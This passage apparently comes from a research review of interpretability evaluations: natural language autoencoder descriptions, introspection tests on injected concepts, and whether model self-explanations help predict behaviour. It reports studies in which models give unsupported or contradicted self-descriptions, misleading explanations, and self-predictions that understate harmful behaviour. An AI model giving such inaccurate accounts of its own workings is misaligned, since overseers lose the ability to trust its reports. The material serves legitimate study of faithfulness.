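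Changing one word mattered little because it moved the reconstruction almost at right angles to its existing error. The reconstructed vector already differed from the true one by about 22 degrees, and the edit moved it by 1.6 degrees, so it ended up about as far from the target as before. On average, a false claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, and using the description of another activation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

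Denamganaï's conclusion about truth is weakened by the assumption that the verbalizer's original description is true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of claims from Anthropic's released NLA for the same model were unsupported or contradicted, so many of the edits may have replaced one false claim with another. The experiment is still good evidence that the reconstructor barely responds to small changes in content. Denamganaï did not test a judge that reads the conversation, and such a judge might solve the task easily.

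### Why the objective permits false claims

The loss compares a reconstructed vector with the original, and at no point compares the description with the facts. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "forest" for every market and "market" for every forest. A reconstructor that learned the swap would produce the same vectors as before. More generally, if s is any reversible change to the descriptions, V is the verbalizer and R is the reconstructor, then

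R(s⁻¹(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The reconstruction error is therefore identical whether the descriptions are true or systematically false. The warm start and the style penalty make such wholesale swaps unlikely, but neither checks individual claims. Šekrst and Geld likewise argue, on conceptual grounds, that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to recover the activation, which is possible without describing the activation faithfully.

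Training removes text that carries no information. In one of the replicators' experiments, every description in the warm start ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared within the first 100 of 780 training steps. It could not help distinguish activations because it was the same in every description, whereas a false name can help if it tends to appear with a certain kind of text.

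The objective can also fail to reward a true and informative claim. Lek and colleagues prove this for vectors of length 1, where

‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2(h · ĥ)

If μ is the mean of all the activations that fit a description, the lowest possible average error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, which depends only on the mean. Suppose four equally likely activations point up, down, left and right. Correctly describing one as "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right still average to zero, as all four did. The lowest possible average error is 2 with or without the description, so the description doesn't improve the verbalizer's score.

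### Changing the reward

To fix this, Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, which gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy vector lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor, and the verbalizer gets credit for it. They compared Flow-NLA with standard training on three models.

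| Model | Training | Text classification | Choosing the continuation | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing faults per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 97.6% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 96.6% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 96.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 96.2% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 96.0% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
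| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 95.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA makes fewer false claims with little loss of information, but most of its claims still lack support. The new reward doesn't check facts either, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still favor unsupported wording. They also caution that other differences between the runs limit how much of the improvement they can credit to the new objective.

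A more direct approach is to reward accuracy. *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* adds a bonus for names and numbers that appear in the source text. Over 800 steps, the share of matching items rose from 0.124 to 0.417 while the FVE stayed at about 0.42, so accuracy and reconstruction need not conflict. But this share is also the training reward, and because it counts exact matches with the input, it directly encourages text inversion.

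*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a broader reward. Claude Opus 4.8 rates each description from 1 to 9, checking claims about the text against the text and claims about what comes next against continuations sampled from the model. The second check uses more than the input text, but a model that sees only that text could also predict continuations. In the same study, having the reconstructor rebuild activations from five layers instead of one had no clear benefit.

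Dingeto changes the target model instead. During training, small linear classifiers predict chosen facts from its activations, and their errors count toward the model's loss, which encourages it to keep those facts easy to read. On Pythia-160M, a new verbalizer then named words from the context correctly 44% of the time, compared with 6% for a control model. The method covers only facts that researchers choose in advance, and a linear probe, which is simpler, identifies them more accurately. At the verbalizer's level of recall, about 80% of the probe's words were correct, compared with 44% to 63% of the verbalizer's across runs.

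## Introspection tests against probes that see only the input

A linear probe can also check the more ambitious claim that models can introspect, meaning that they can report their own internal states when asked. If they could, they could explain themselves without a verbalizer or an SAE. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that models can have privileged access to their own states on certain tasks, but not universally or reliably. Much of the disagreement is about which baseline a model's self-reports have to beat.

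### What the baseline has to see

A self-report can be correct without introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature. If the sleeper wakes, reads the thermometer and reports a fever, the report is right, but anyone else in the room could have made it. They therefore count a report as introspection only if the process behind it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

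The baseline should be given everything the model could use except the internal state in question: the prompt, any worked examples and any text the model has already written. If the baseline lacks one of these, the model can outperform it by using the missing information.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, state the condition in terms of information. The hidden state h(t) should reveal a lot about y, the label to report, and the input t should reveal very little about it. An ordinary run of a model can't strictly meet this condition, as the comparison of verbalizers with text-only models showed. The condition makes sense when the observer can't rerun the model, or when a researcher changes the hidden state directly. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments of both kinds.

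### Labels made from a model's own activations

The first experiment, by Ji-An and colleagues, is modeled on biofeedback, in which people watch a readout of their heart rate or brain activity and learn to regulate it. The researchers pick a direction in the model's activation space, measure how far each sentence's activation lies along it, and split the sentences into a high group and a low group. They show the model some sentences with their group labels and ask it to label a new one. Because the labels come from activations, the researchers took success as evidence that the model monitors its own activity.

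The sentences describe everyday actions, some of them unethical, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her. One way to choose the direction is to train a classifier on the activations to recognize unethical actions. The labels then largely follow the ethics of the sentence, so a model can learn them from the examples as it would in any other classification task. Singh and colleagues prevented this by shuffling the ethical labels before training the classifier. The classifier still defines a direction in activation space, but one unrelated to what the sentences mean. On the new labels, the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell from well above chance to near what a model would get by always giving the more common label.

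The drop is good evidence that meaning explains the original scores. It is weaker evidence that models can't read their own activations, because an arbitrary direction among thousands of dimensions may be hard to learn from a few hundred examples, even with full access to the activations. A classifier trained on the activations with the same examples would show how well the direction can be learned from them.

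The other method of choosing the direction ignores ethics and uses the first principal component, along which the activations vary most. For this direction, Singh and colleagues used a layer-0 probe, a linear classifier trained on the average of the fixed token embeddings that enter the network's first layer. The probe therefore has information about the words in a sentence, but none about what the model computed from them. Given the same number of examples as the models, between 100 and 400, the probe usually predicted the labels as well as the models did or better.

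### Two names are enough

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used a similar design to test whether models can monitor their beliefs. They gave a model a false claim, for instance that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly its activations encoded each answer. To do this, they used Patchscopes to generate text from the activation at every layer and step of the model's response. The belief dominance of an answer b, for a response of |g| tokens and a model with L layers, is

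BD(b) = (1 / (|g| · L)) Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(hᵢₗ, b)

where ψ is 1 if b appears in the text generated from activation hᵢₗ and 0 otherwise. They sorted these scores into three groups and asked the model to predict the group after seeing 30 examples.

Singh and colleagues trained two probes, each on the layer-0 embeddings of two names. One probe received the subject and the false answer (France and Rome), and the other received the true and false answers (Paris and Rome). Neither received the prompt or any sign of a conflict. The table gives accuracy at predicting the group.

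| Method | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common group | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Model's own prediction | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Probe, subject and false answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Probe, true and false answers | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

For the false answer, both models do worse than a constant guess, so there is no success to explain. The comparison is cleaner on a test set with three equal groups, where the floor is 0.33 in every column. On that set, the models scored between 0.39 and 0.47 and the first probe scored between 0.49 and 0.53, so the probe's baseline share is above 1 in all four columns.

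The probes had a large advantage, however, since they trained on 450 examples and the models saw 30. The result shows that two names are enough to predict the labels, not that a probe learns them more efficiently than a model. Singh and colleagues suspect that how common the names are explains much of the result, because models recall facts about well-known things more reliably.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a vector for the false answer, and the model then predicted higher dominance for that answer and lower dominance for the true answer. Singh and colleagues reply that the model may be computing its prediction directly from the two names, in which case the injection would alter that computation too.

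### Detecting an injected concept

Injecting a concept into a model's activations is a stronger test when the prompt contains no clue to the concept. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded Claude's activations for "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added the resulting vector to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

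A text-only observer could only guess the word. Lindsey used 50 words, so always guessing the same one would be right at most 2% of the time. Lindsey also counted only answers that reported the injection before mentioning the concept, which stops the model from inferring the concept from its own output. To check whether injection might simply make the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, and "yes" became no more common.

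Even with these controls, a model might notice something odd without registering that the oddity is in its activations. To test this, Singh and colleagues added a third condition, in which they made no injection and instead began the prompt with sentences telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. They first allowed only two answers, an injected thought or no interference. A model that specifically detects injections should report no interference in the new condition. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model reported an injected thought.

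| Model | No interference | Concept injected | Concept pushed by the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 10.9 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6 | 35.8 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when the prompt pushed a concept as when the researchers injected one. Llama 3.1 70B detected real injections with few false alarms, but it also reported injections when only the prompt had changed. Qwen almost never reported anything, so its results don't help decide between the explanations.

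Singh and colleagues then added "prompt manipulation" as a third answer, and no model reliably distinguished the two kinds of interference. Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. With one wording of the question, Llama 70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
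| Pushed a concept in the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When Llama reported interference of either kind, its answer was injection 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after a prompt manipulation. Llama was at best slightly sensitive to the difference, and the results varied widely between concepts.

The failure is weaker evidence about introspection than it first appears, because Llama may simply be bad at the task. A rule that searched the visible text for sentences about obsession would catch the manipulated prompt every time, but Llama recognized it in only 28% of trials. The injection layer also matters. Singh and colleagues searched layers 2 to 79 of Llama 70B and got the best detection at layer 2, where changing an activation is close to changing the word itself. Lindsey's best layer was about two thirds of the way through Claude. Singh and colleagues could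 not test Claude because outsiders have no access to its activations.

When Lindsey injected a concept into Claude models' activations for an unrelated sentence, the models could often name the concept and still copy out the sentence correctly. This is some evidence that they did not simply mistake the injection for text.

Naming an injected concept is harder than noticing the injection. Singh and colleagues cite work by Lederman and Mahowald in which models noticed that something had happened but made common guesses such as "apple" when naming the concept. Any test of naming should therefore include a baseline that always guesses the most popular word.

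### What outside observers can predict

Song and colleagues compared how well models and outside observers could judge a different state, the model's sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses among likely next tokens. An earlier study had asked a model to write a sentence and then judge from it whether its temperature was high or low, and had counted this as introspection. Song and colleagues repeated the exercise with four GPT and Gemini models. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same prompt and sentence, and none of them did better than guessing.

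Temperature is an unusually hard case, though. The sampling software applies it to the network's final scores, so it affects the activations only through the words already chosen. A model that fails to report its temperature may still be able to report what its activations do contain.

Introspection would be most useful for predicting how a model will behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested such predictions in *Strangers to Themselves*, using nine behavioral evaluations and 12 model configurations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, with a separate rate for each exam subject. Each model predicted its own rate in each condition, such as an exam subject. The overall score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates, averaged over models and evaluations.

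| Information provided | Model, about itself | Same model, about AI in general | Other predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models' reports about themselves) |
| The model's record in other conditions | 0.19 | – | 0.28 (outside analyst) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models' predictions about themselves) |

The outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, was given the identity and record of each model it profiled. Its predictions beat the models' own by 0.10 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19). Claude may just be better at reading such records than the smaller models in the test. But the models also predicted their own behavior no better from their own record than from another model's, which suggests that they added no private information to the record.

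The last figure in the table, 0.35, comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels some of their errors. The question about AI in general is a fairer baseline because the same model answers it with the same information. Its baseline share is 1.17, with a floor of 0. Asking about the model itself had one consistent effect, lowering the predicted rate of harmful behavior (by 0.15 when the model had only a description).

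On some evaluations there was little self-knowledge to find. The other models' average measured behavior correlated at 0.53 with a model's own rates, and on a test of which subjects are hard for models, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. Predictions made from the exact questions added slightly to what could be predicted from other models' behavior (a partial correlation of 0.12), which could reflect self-knowledge or a good reading of the questions.

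### Predicting one's own answers

Models do better when they predict a single answer of their own. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked a model to predict some property of the answer it would give to a prompt, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. Before fine-tuning, models did about as well as a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that type of question. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behavior raised its accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%.

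Binder and colleagues also trained a second model on the same examples of the first one's behavior. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. When they fine-tuned a model further to change its behavior, its predictions changed to match without new training in self-prediction. Self-prediction failed on longer outputs, such as stories.

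Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found a smaller advantage without any fine-tuning in *Me, Myself, and π*. On four tasks, including naming a given word of a future reply, models on average predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021).

Models therefore predict their own behavior more accurately than outside observers do, even observers trained on that behavior. But Binder and colleagues point out that a model could succeed by self-simulation, computing its answer internally and then reading off the second character. An outsider could do the same by running the model, as in the test with deleted hints. Read strictly, Song and colleagues' definition excludes this case, although they cite it as evidence of privileged access. The trained explainers that describe their own features best have a similar advantage, which comes largely from sharing the target's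 weights or format. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) accordingly controls for how similar two models' predictions are.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that predicting how often a model would behave a certain way across many prompts is harder because no single run computes that rate, whereas a single run does compute the model's answer to one prompt.

### Reporting preferences the model has learned

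An answer can be simulated, but the reasons for a choice are harder to get that way. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between condos. Each option x had five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the character preferred the option with the higher value of

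U(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

The researchers drew the weights w at random between −100 and 100. The models never saw these weights, only 50 choices per character. In separate conversations, the researchers then asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute.

| Correlation with the weights the model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Model before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
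| Model after learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Model after further training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row is a text-only baseline: the original model is given the same question and can answer only from common sense. The baseline share is 0.19 for GPT-4o and about zero for GPT-4o mini, so common sense explains little of the result.

An observer with the training data would do much better, because a logistic regression fitted to the 50 choices should recover the weights fairly well. Plunkett and colleagues used the same technique on new choices to measure what the models had learned. Under Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection, the observer has the model's training data, so these reports may not qualify. They are still useful when nobody has the data, or when nobody knows which preferences to look for.

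### How the report is produced

A model's report about its own states may be more accurate than any outside observer's and still not come from a process that monitors those states. Singh and colleagues note that a model labeling a review as positive uses its own hidden state, as it does in every task, yet nobody would call that introspection. They reserve the term for second-order processes, which are computations about the model's other computations. Lindsey likewise requires that a report be accurate and depend causally on the state it describes, without that dependence passing through the model's own output. Lindsey also requires the model to represent the fact that it is in that state before reporting it, but acknowledges having only indirect evidence for this.

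In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for the introspective process itself. They repeated the preference experiment on Qwen3 32B and tested the model at different points in training. After 1,000 steps, its choices matched the intended weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model was never trained on reports. A model's reports can therefore fail to match its choices, and accurate reports took much longer to appear than the intended choices.

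They then scored how much each part of the trained weights contributed to the models' choices and to their reports. The two sets of scores had a cosine similarity of 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports, compared with 0.08 in 32 models with inaccurate ones. This suggests that accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as the choices. But all the accurate models started from the later checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier, so longer training could also explain some of the difference.

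In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), a model must report which position in a text received an injection. The text is the same in every trial, so an observer who sees only the text can only guess. The study also finds that different components affect whether the model reports an injection and which position it names. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) finds that the components that detect anomalies also help a model report signals that arise in normal operation. Its results neither support nor rule out privileged access in models without fine-tuning. It proposes testing for such access by training a different model to predict the same reports.

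*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) combines several of the missing controls. It compares a model's reports with those made after a random activation change of similar impact, with the guesses of an observer who reads only the visible output, and with a linear probe on the same activations. So far, it has properly matched the impact of the random change in only one of eight models.

*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) trains models to report facts about their ordinary operation, without using injections. Some models send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and one task is to name the expert that a given layer ranked highest for a given token. The text doesn't reveal the answer, and a random guess among 256 experts would be right 0.4% of the time. But if a layer tends to send the same token to the same expert, a model could learn the usual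 expert for each token without reading its current state. A lookup table of each token's most frequent expert would be a much better baseline than the random guess.

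## Self-explanations against predictors that do without them

People usually want a model to explain an answer so that they can predict what it will do next. Simulatability tests measure how much an explanation helps a predictor do this. Explanations usually raise the predictor's accuracy, but the gain is smaller for stronger predictors, and most of it remains when a different model writes the explanation.

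### How the test works

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, the predictor uses a question and the model's explanation to predict the model's answer. In counterfactual simulation, it also receives that answer and predicts how the model will answer an altered question.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) pointed out that a predictor may guess correctly from the question alone, or because the explanation restates the answer. It addresses the first problem by subtracting the accuracy of a predictor that sees only the question. Counterfactual simulation reduces the second problem, because the predictor has to answer a different question from the one explained.

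A predictor that already does well leaves little room for improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the fraction of a predictor's errors that the explanation removes. If accuracy is 0.70 without the explanation and 0.79 with it, the NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. The baseline share is the fraction of the above-chance accuracy that the predictor achieves without the explanation. If guessing between two answers gives an accuracy of 0.5, the baseline share here is 0.20/0.29 = 0.69.

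### What self-explanations add

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Six of their seven datasets are tables of records, such as patients with or without heart disease, and the seventh consists of dilemmas for self-driving cars. For example, a model was given a patient's details, predicted whether the patient had heart disease and explained why. A predictor then guessed the model's answer for a second patient from the same dataset who differed in at most two details. The study used 7,000 such pairs of questions and five predictors, all language models.

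Without explanations, the predictors were right 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the model they were predicting. Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 37%), and the gain was statistically significant for all 18 models. With a floor of 50%, the predictors without explanations have baseline shares between 0.65 and 0.81.

NSG varied widely between datasets, with a mean of 43% for predicting diabetes and 6% for the driving dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30%, so its explanations made the predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, instead of swerving into four women on a crossing. It cited a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the genders.

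Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it, which happened in 6% to 15% of cases. This rate also needs a baseline, because all five would sometimes be wrong without the explanation. Some of these failures occur because models answer the same question differently on different runs, and an explanation of a single answer can't fully predict that variation.

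### Explanations written by another model

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation | Baseline share |
|---|---|---|---|
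| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 0.88 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 0.92 |

A share of 0 means no improvement over a predictor given no explanation. A model's own explanations were significantly better in every family, but only by about one percentage point of accuracy or less. Mayne and colleagues attribute this advantage to privileged access, a claim that depends on the same dispute about baselines as the introspection tests.

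One example illustrates the advantage of a model's own explanation over another model's. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 emphasized her short time there, while Claude emphasized her low pay and junior position for someone of her age and education. The models then considered a second employee, who had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' answers about the second employee when given each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

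The outside models in this control explained their own answers without studying the other model's behavior, so an outside model that had seen many of the other model's past answers might write a more useful explanation.

### Stronger and weaker predictors

An appendix to the same paper describes a different baseline, in which the predictor sees only the second question, without the first question or the model's answer. Explanations still helped, but this baseline is easier to beat because the measured gain also includes whatever the predictor learns from the first answer. The largest gain was for Qwen 3 0.6B, which had the smallest in the main test. That model gives almost the same answer to every question in a dataset, so a predictor can learn a lot about it from a single answer.

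The main test's baseline also depends on which model is used as the predictor. A false change occurs when the predictor predicts that the model's answer will change but it stays the same.

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | False changes without | False changes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
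| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

False changes are given as a percentage of the cases where the answer stayed the same. The two strongest predictors gained about half as much from explanations as the others did. Gemini 3 Flash without explanations was more accurate than Qwen3-32B or gpt-oss-20b with them. This comparison is rough because the two strongest predictors made only about a sixth as many predictions as the others.

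The weaker predictors expected far too many changes, which suggests a very simple baseline that always predicts the model will repeat its first answer. Mayne and colleagues didn't include this baseline in their comparisons. Its accuracy would equal the share of pairs in which the answer stays the same. If that share were 80%, the baseline would do about as well as most predictors with explanations.

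The table also narrows down how the explanations could be helping. They reduced gpt-oss-20b's false changes by 17.2 points and raised its overall accuracy by 10.9 points. If more than about 63% of answers stayed the same, the drop in false changes would account for the whole gain, and the explanations would have made this predictor worse at spotting real changes. If fewer stayed the same, the simple rule would score below 63% and would be a weak baseline. We would need to know how often answers changed to tell which case applies.

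### Simulators that know only the class names

A predictor may also score well because it can do the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models, which they call simulators, predict the output of small text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's occupation from a short biography. The fullest prompts contained 20 texts with the classifier's predictions and explanations of those predictions. The most basic contained only a task description and the class names.

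Simulators with the basic prompt scored above 0.7 on several datasets. This is higher than it sounds, because the researchers had chosen the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. If a simulator matches a share c of the classifier's correct predictions and a share e of its errors, its score is

score = ½c + ½e

A simulator that always gave the true class would have c = 1 and e = 0, for a score of 0.5. To reach 0.7, a simulator needs e = 0.4 if c = 1, and a higher e if c is lower. So the simulators reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors without seeing any of its predictions, probably because the same texts confuse both models or because some of the "true" labels are doubtful.

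Poché and colleagues found that explanations made little difference. They tried concepts extracted from the classifier's activations, lists of influential words, and written rationales. For three of the four simulators, concepts generally raised scores by one to three points, while word lists and rationales raised them less or not at all. Explanations lowered the scores of the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. The simulators gave the same prediction under any two prompt types 77% to 90% of the time.

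Even poor explanations did not visibly lower performance. One method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", and marked it as evidence against that class. Another described the concept with "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", and marked it as evidence for the class. Both methods averaged 0.712 on the set of biographies that included dentists.

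IMDB film reviews are the clearest case of a simulator solving the task instead of predicting the classifier. Given only the class names, every simulator matched the true sentiment of more than 90% of the reviews. Under all prompts, the simulators agreed with the classifier on between 45% and 53% of the reviews, no better than guessing. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly was harder.

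### When the class names are hidden

An earlier version of this test was meant to block the shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" and "Class_2". A simulator can then no longer answer from general knowledge, unless the explanation reveals which label means "surgeon".

Poché and colleagues added a baseline called classes-as-concepts, whose only concepts are the class names. It explains a prediction of "Class_0" by naming the concept "surgeon", which reveals what the label means but nothing about how the classifier works. When the class names were visible, the baseline's average score was within 0.002 of the score with no explanation. When they were hidden, it scored 0.138 higher than no explanation and beat every concept method.

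The best real method, a sparse autoencoder, scored 0.022 lower than the trivial baseline. The baseline improved on the score without explanations by 0.138 and the autoencoder by 0.116, a ratio of 1.19. The autoencoder's concepts may well have helped in the same way as the baseline, because "Dentistry" and "teeth" also reveal which label stands for dentists. Subtracting the score of a simulator without explanations does not correct for this, because that simulator has at best 20 example predictions to work out the labels' meanings from, and about half of those predictions are wrong.

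### Human and model judges

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the counterfactual test with both language models and people. They used yes-or-no questions that required some general knowledge and altered them in seven ways, such as replacing "all" with "some". Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker judge, GPT-3.5, and by about 15 for a stronger one, GPT-4.1.

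Much of this gain comes from the scoring. The judges could decline to guess, and the researchers counted that as a wrong answer. These are GPT-4.1's results for one set of follow-up questions, using GPT-4's step-by-step explanations:

| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions where it guessed | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Accuracy over all questions | 66.0% | 80.9% |
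| Accuracy when it guessed | 86.0% | 88.1% |

The explanation mainly made the judge answer more often. If a coin flip had replaced each missing answer, the judge's accuracy would have been about 77.6% without the explanation and 85.0% with it, a gain of 7.4 points instead of 14.9.

The 28 human participants had to guess every time, and their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 extra correct answers in 700, a difference small enough to be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. An earlier study with people, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), also found that users' ratings of explanations did not predict how much they helped. Of the five methods it tested, only two produced clear improvements, each in one kind of test.

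Here, always predicting that a model will repeat its first answer is a weak baseline. The models changed their answers on 35% to 53% of the follow-up questions, depending on the type of alteration, so this baseline would be right about 54% of the time on average. People were more accurate than that even without explanations, although they saw only a sample of the questions.

### Rules fitted to past answers

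Poché and colleagues' results do not contradict those of Mayne and colleagues. In the tests on self-explanations, the predictor without the explanation can also solve the task itself, so subtracting its score removes the credit for solving it. The warning about class names applies mainly to studies that report absolute scores. Mayne and colleagues' models also explained their own answers, while the explanations in Poché and colleagues' study came from interpretability tools or a separate language model, so that study tests the scoring method more than it tests self-explanations.

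Neither study shows whether a simple rule fitted to a model's past answers would predict new ones as well as an explanation does. In Mayne and colleagues' test, the predictor without the explanation has access to one past answer. Poché and colleagues gave some of their simulators 20 past predictions, but a simulator may rely on its own knowledge instead, whereas a fitted rule would be based only on those predictions.

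An older benchmark did test such rules. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, collected two small models' answers to yes-or-no questions on topics such as moral dilemmas and hiring. The questions came from templates, and for each template a rule could learn from 500 past answers. GPT-4 saw the ten past questions most similar to the new one, with the model's answers and sometimes with explanations. If y is the model's true probability of answering yes and p is the predicted one, the error on a question is

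KL = y log(y/p) + (1 − y) log((1 − y)/(1 − p))

With natural logarithms, predicting 0.6 when the true probability is 0.8 gives an error of 0.09. The table shows average errors, so lower is better.

| Predictor | Flan-Alpaca 3B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of past answers | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Answer to the most similar past question | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Logistic regression on past answers | 0.11 | 0.09 |
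| GPT-4 without explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with the model's own explanations | 0.10 | 0.10 |

None of the four kinds of explanation that Mills and colleagues tried, including self-explanations, helped on average. With the average of past answers as the floor, logistic regression's baseline share relative to GPT-4 with self-explanations is about 0.8 for the first model and 1.1 for the second. The benchmark was even biased against logistic regression, because the researchers had selected templates on which it did badly.

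GPT-4 was able to use good explanations. When Mills and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple formula and described roughly how it worked, GPT-4's error fell from 0.54 to 0.30, below the 0.35 of logistic regression. The language models' explanations may have been poor, since both models are far weaker than the leading ones in Mayne and colleagues' study. The two studies' results may also differ because ten past answers may already give a predictor most of the information that an explanation would add to a single answer.

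A fitted rule would suit Mayne and colleagues' data well. Each record in the six tables has 8 to 13 features, so a logistic regression could learn to predict a model's answers from its answers to a few hundred other records. It might match the accuracy of predictors given explanations, but it could miss cases where the model's answer depends on a combination of features.

Some tasks have an obvious baseline. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to simulate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads, and then to report those chances. For coins left out of the reporting training, its reports reached an R² of 0.64 against its own flips, where always guessing the average would score 0. Counting the heads in a sample of the model's earlier flips would be a simpler way to estimate each coin's chance.

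*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. It measures the difference in accuracy between two copies of a predictor trained on a model's past outputs, one with explanations and one without. But the predictor trained with explanations also receives one for each new input, so part of its advantage could come from explanations that give away the answer.

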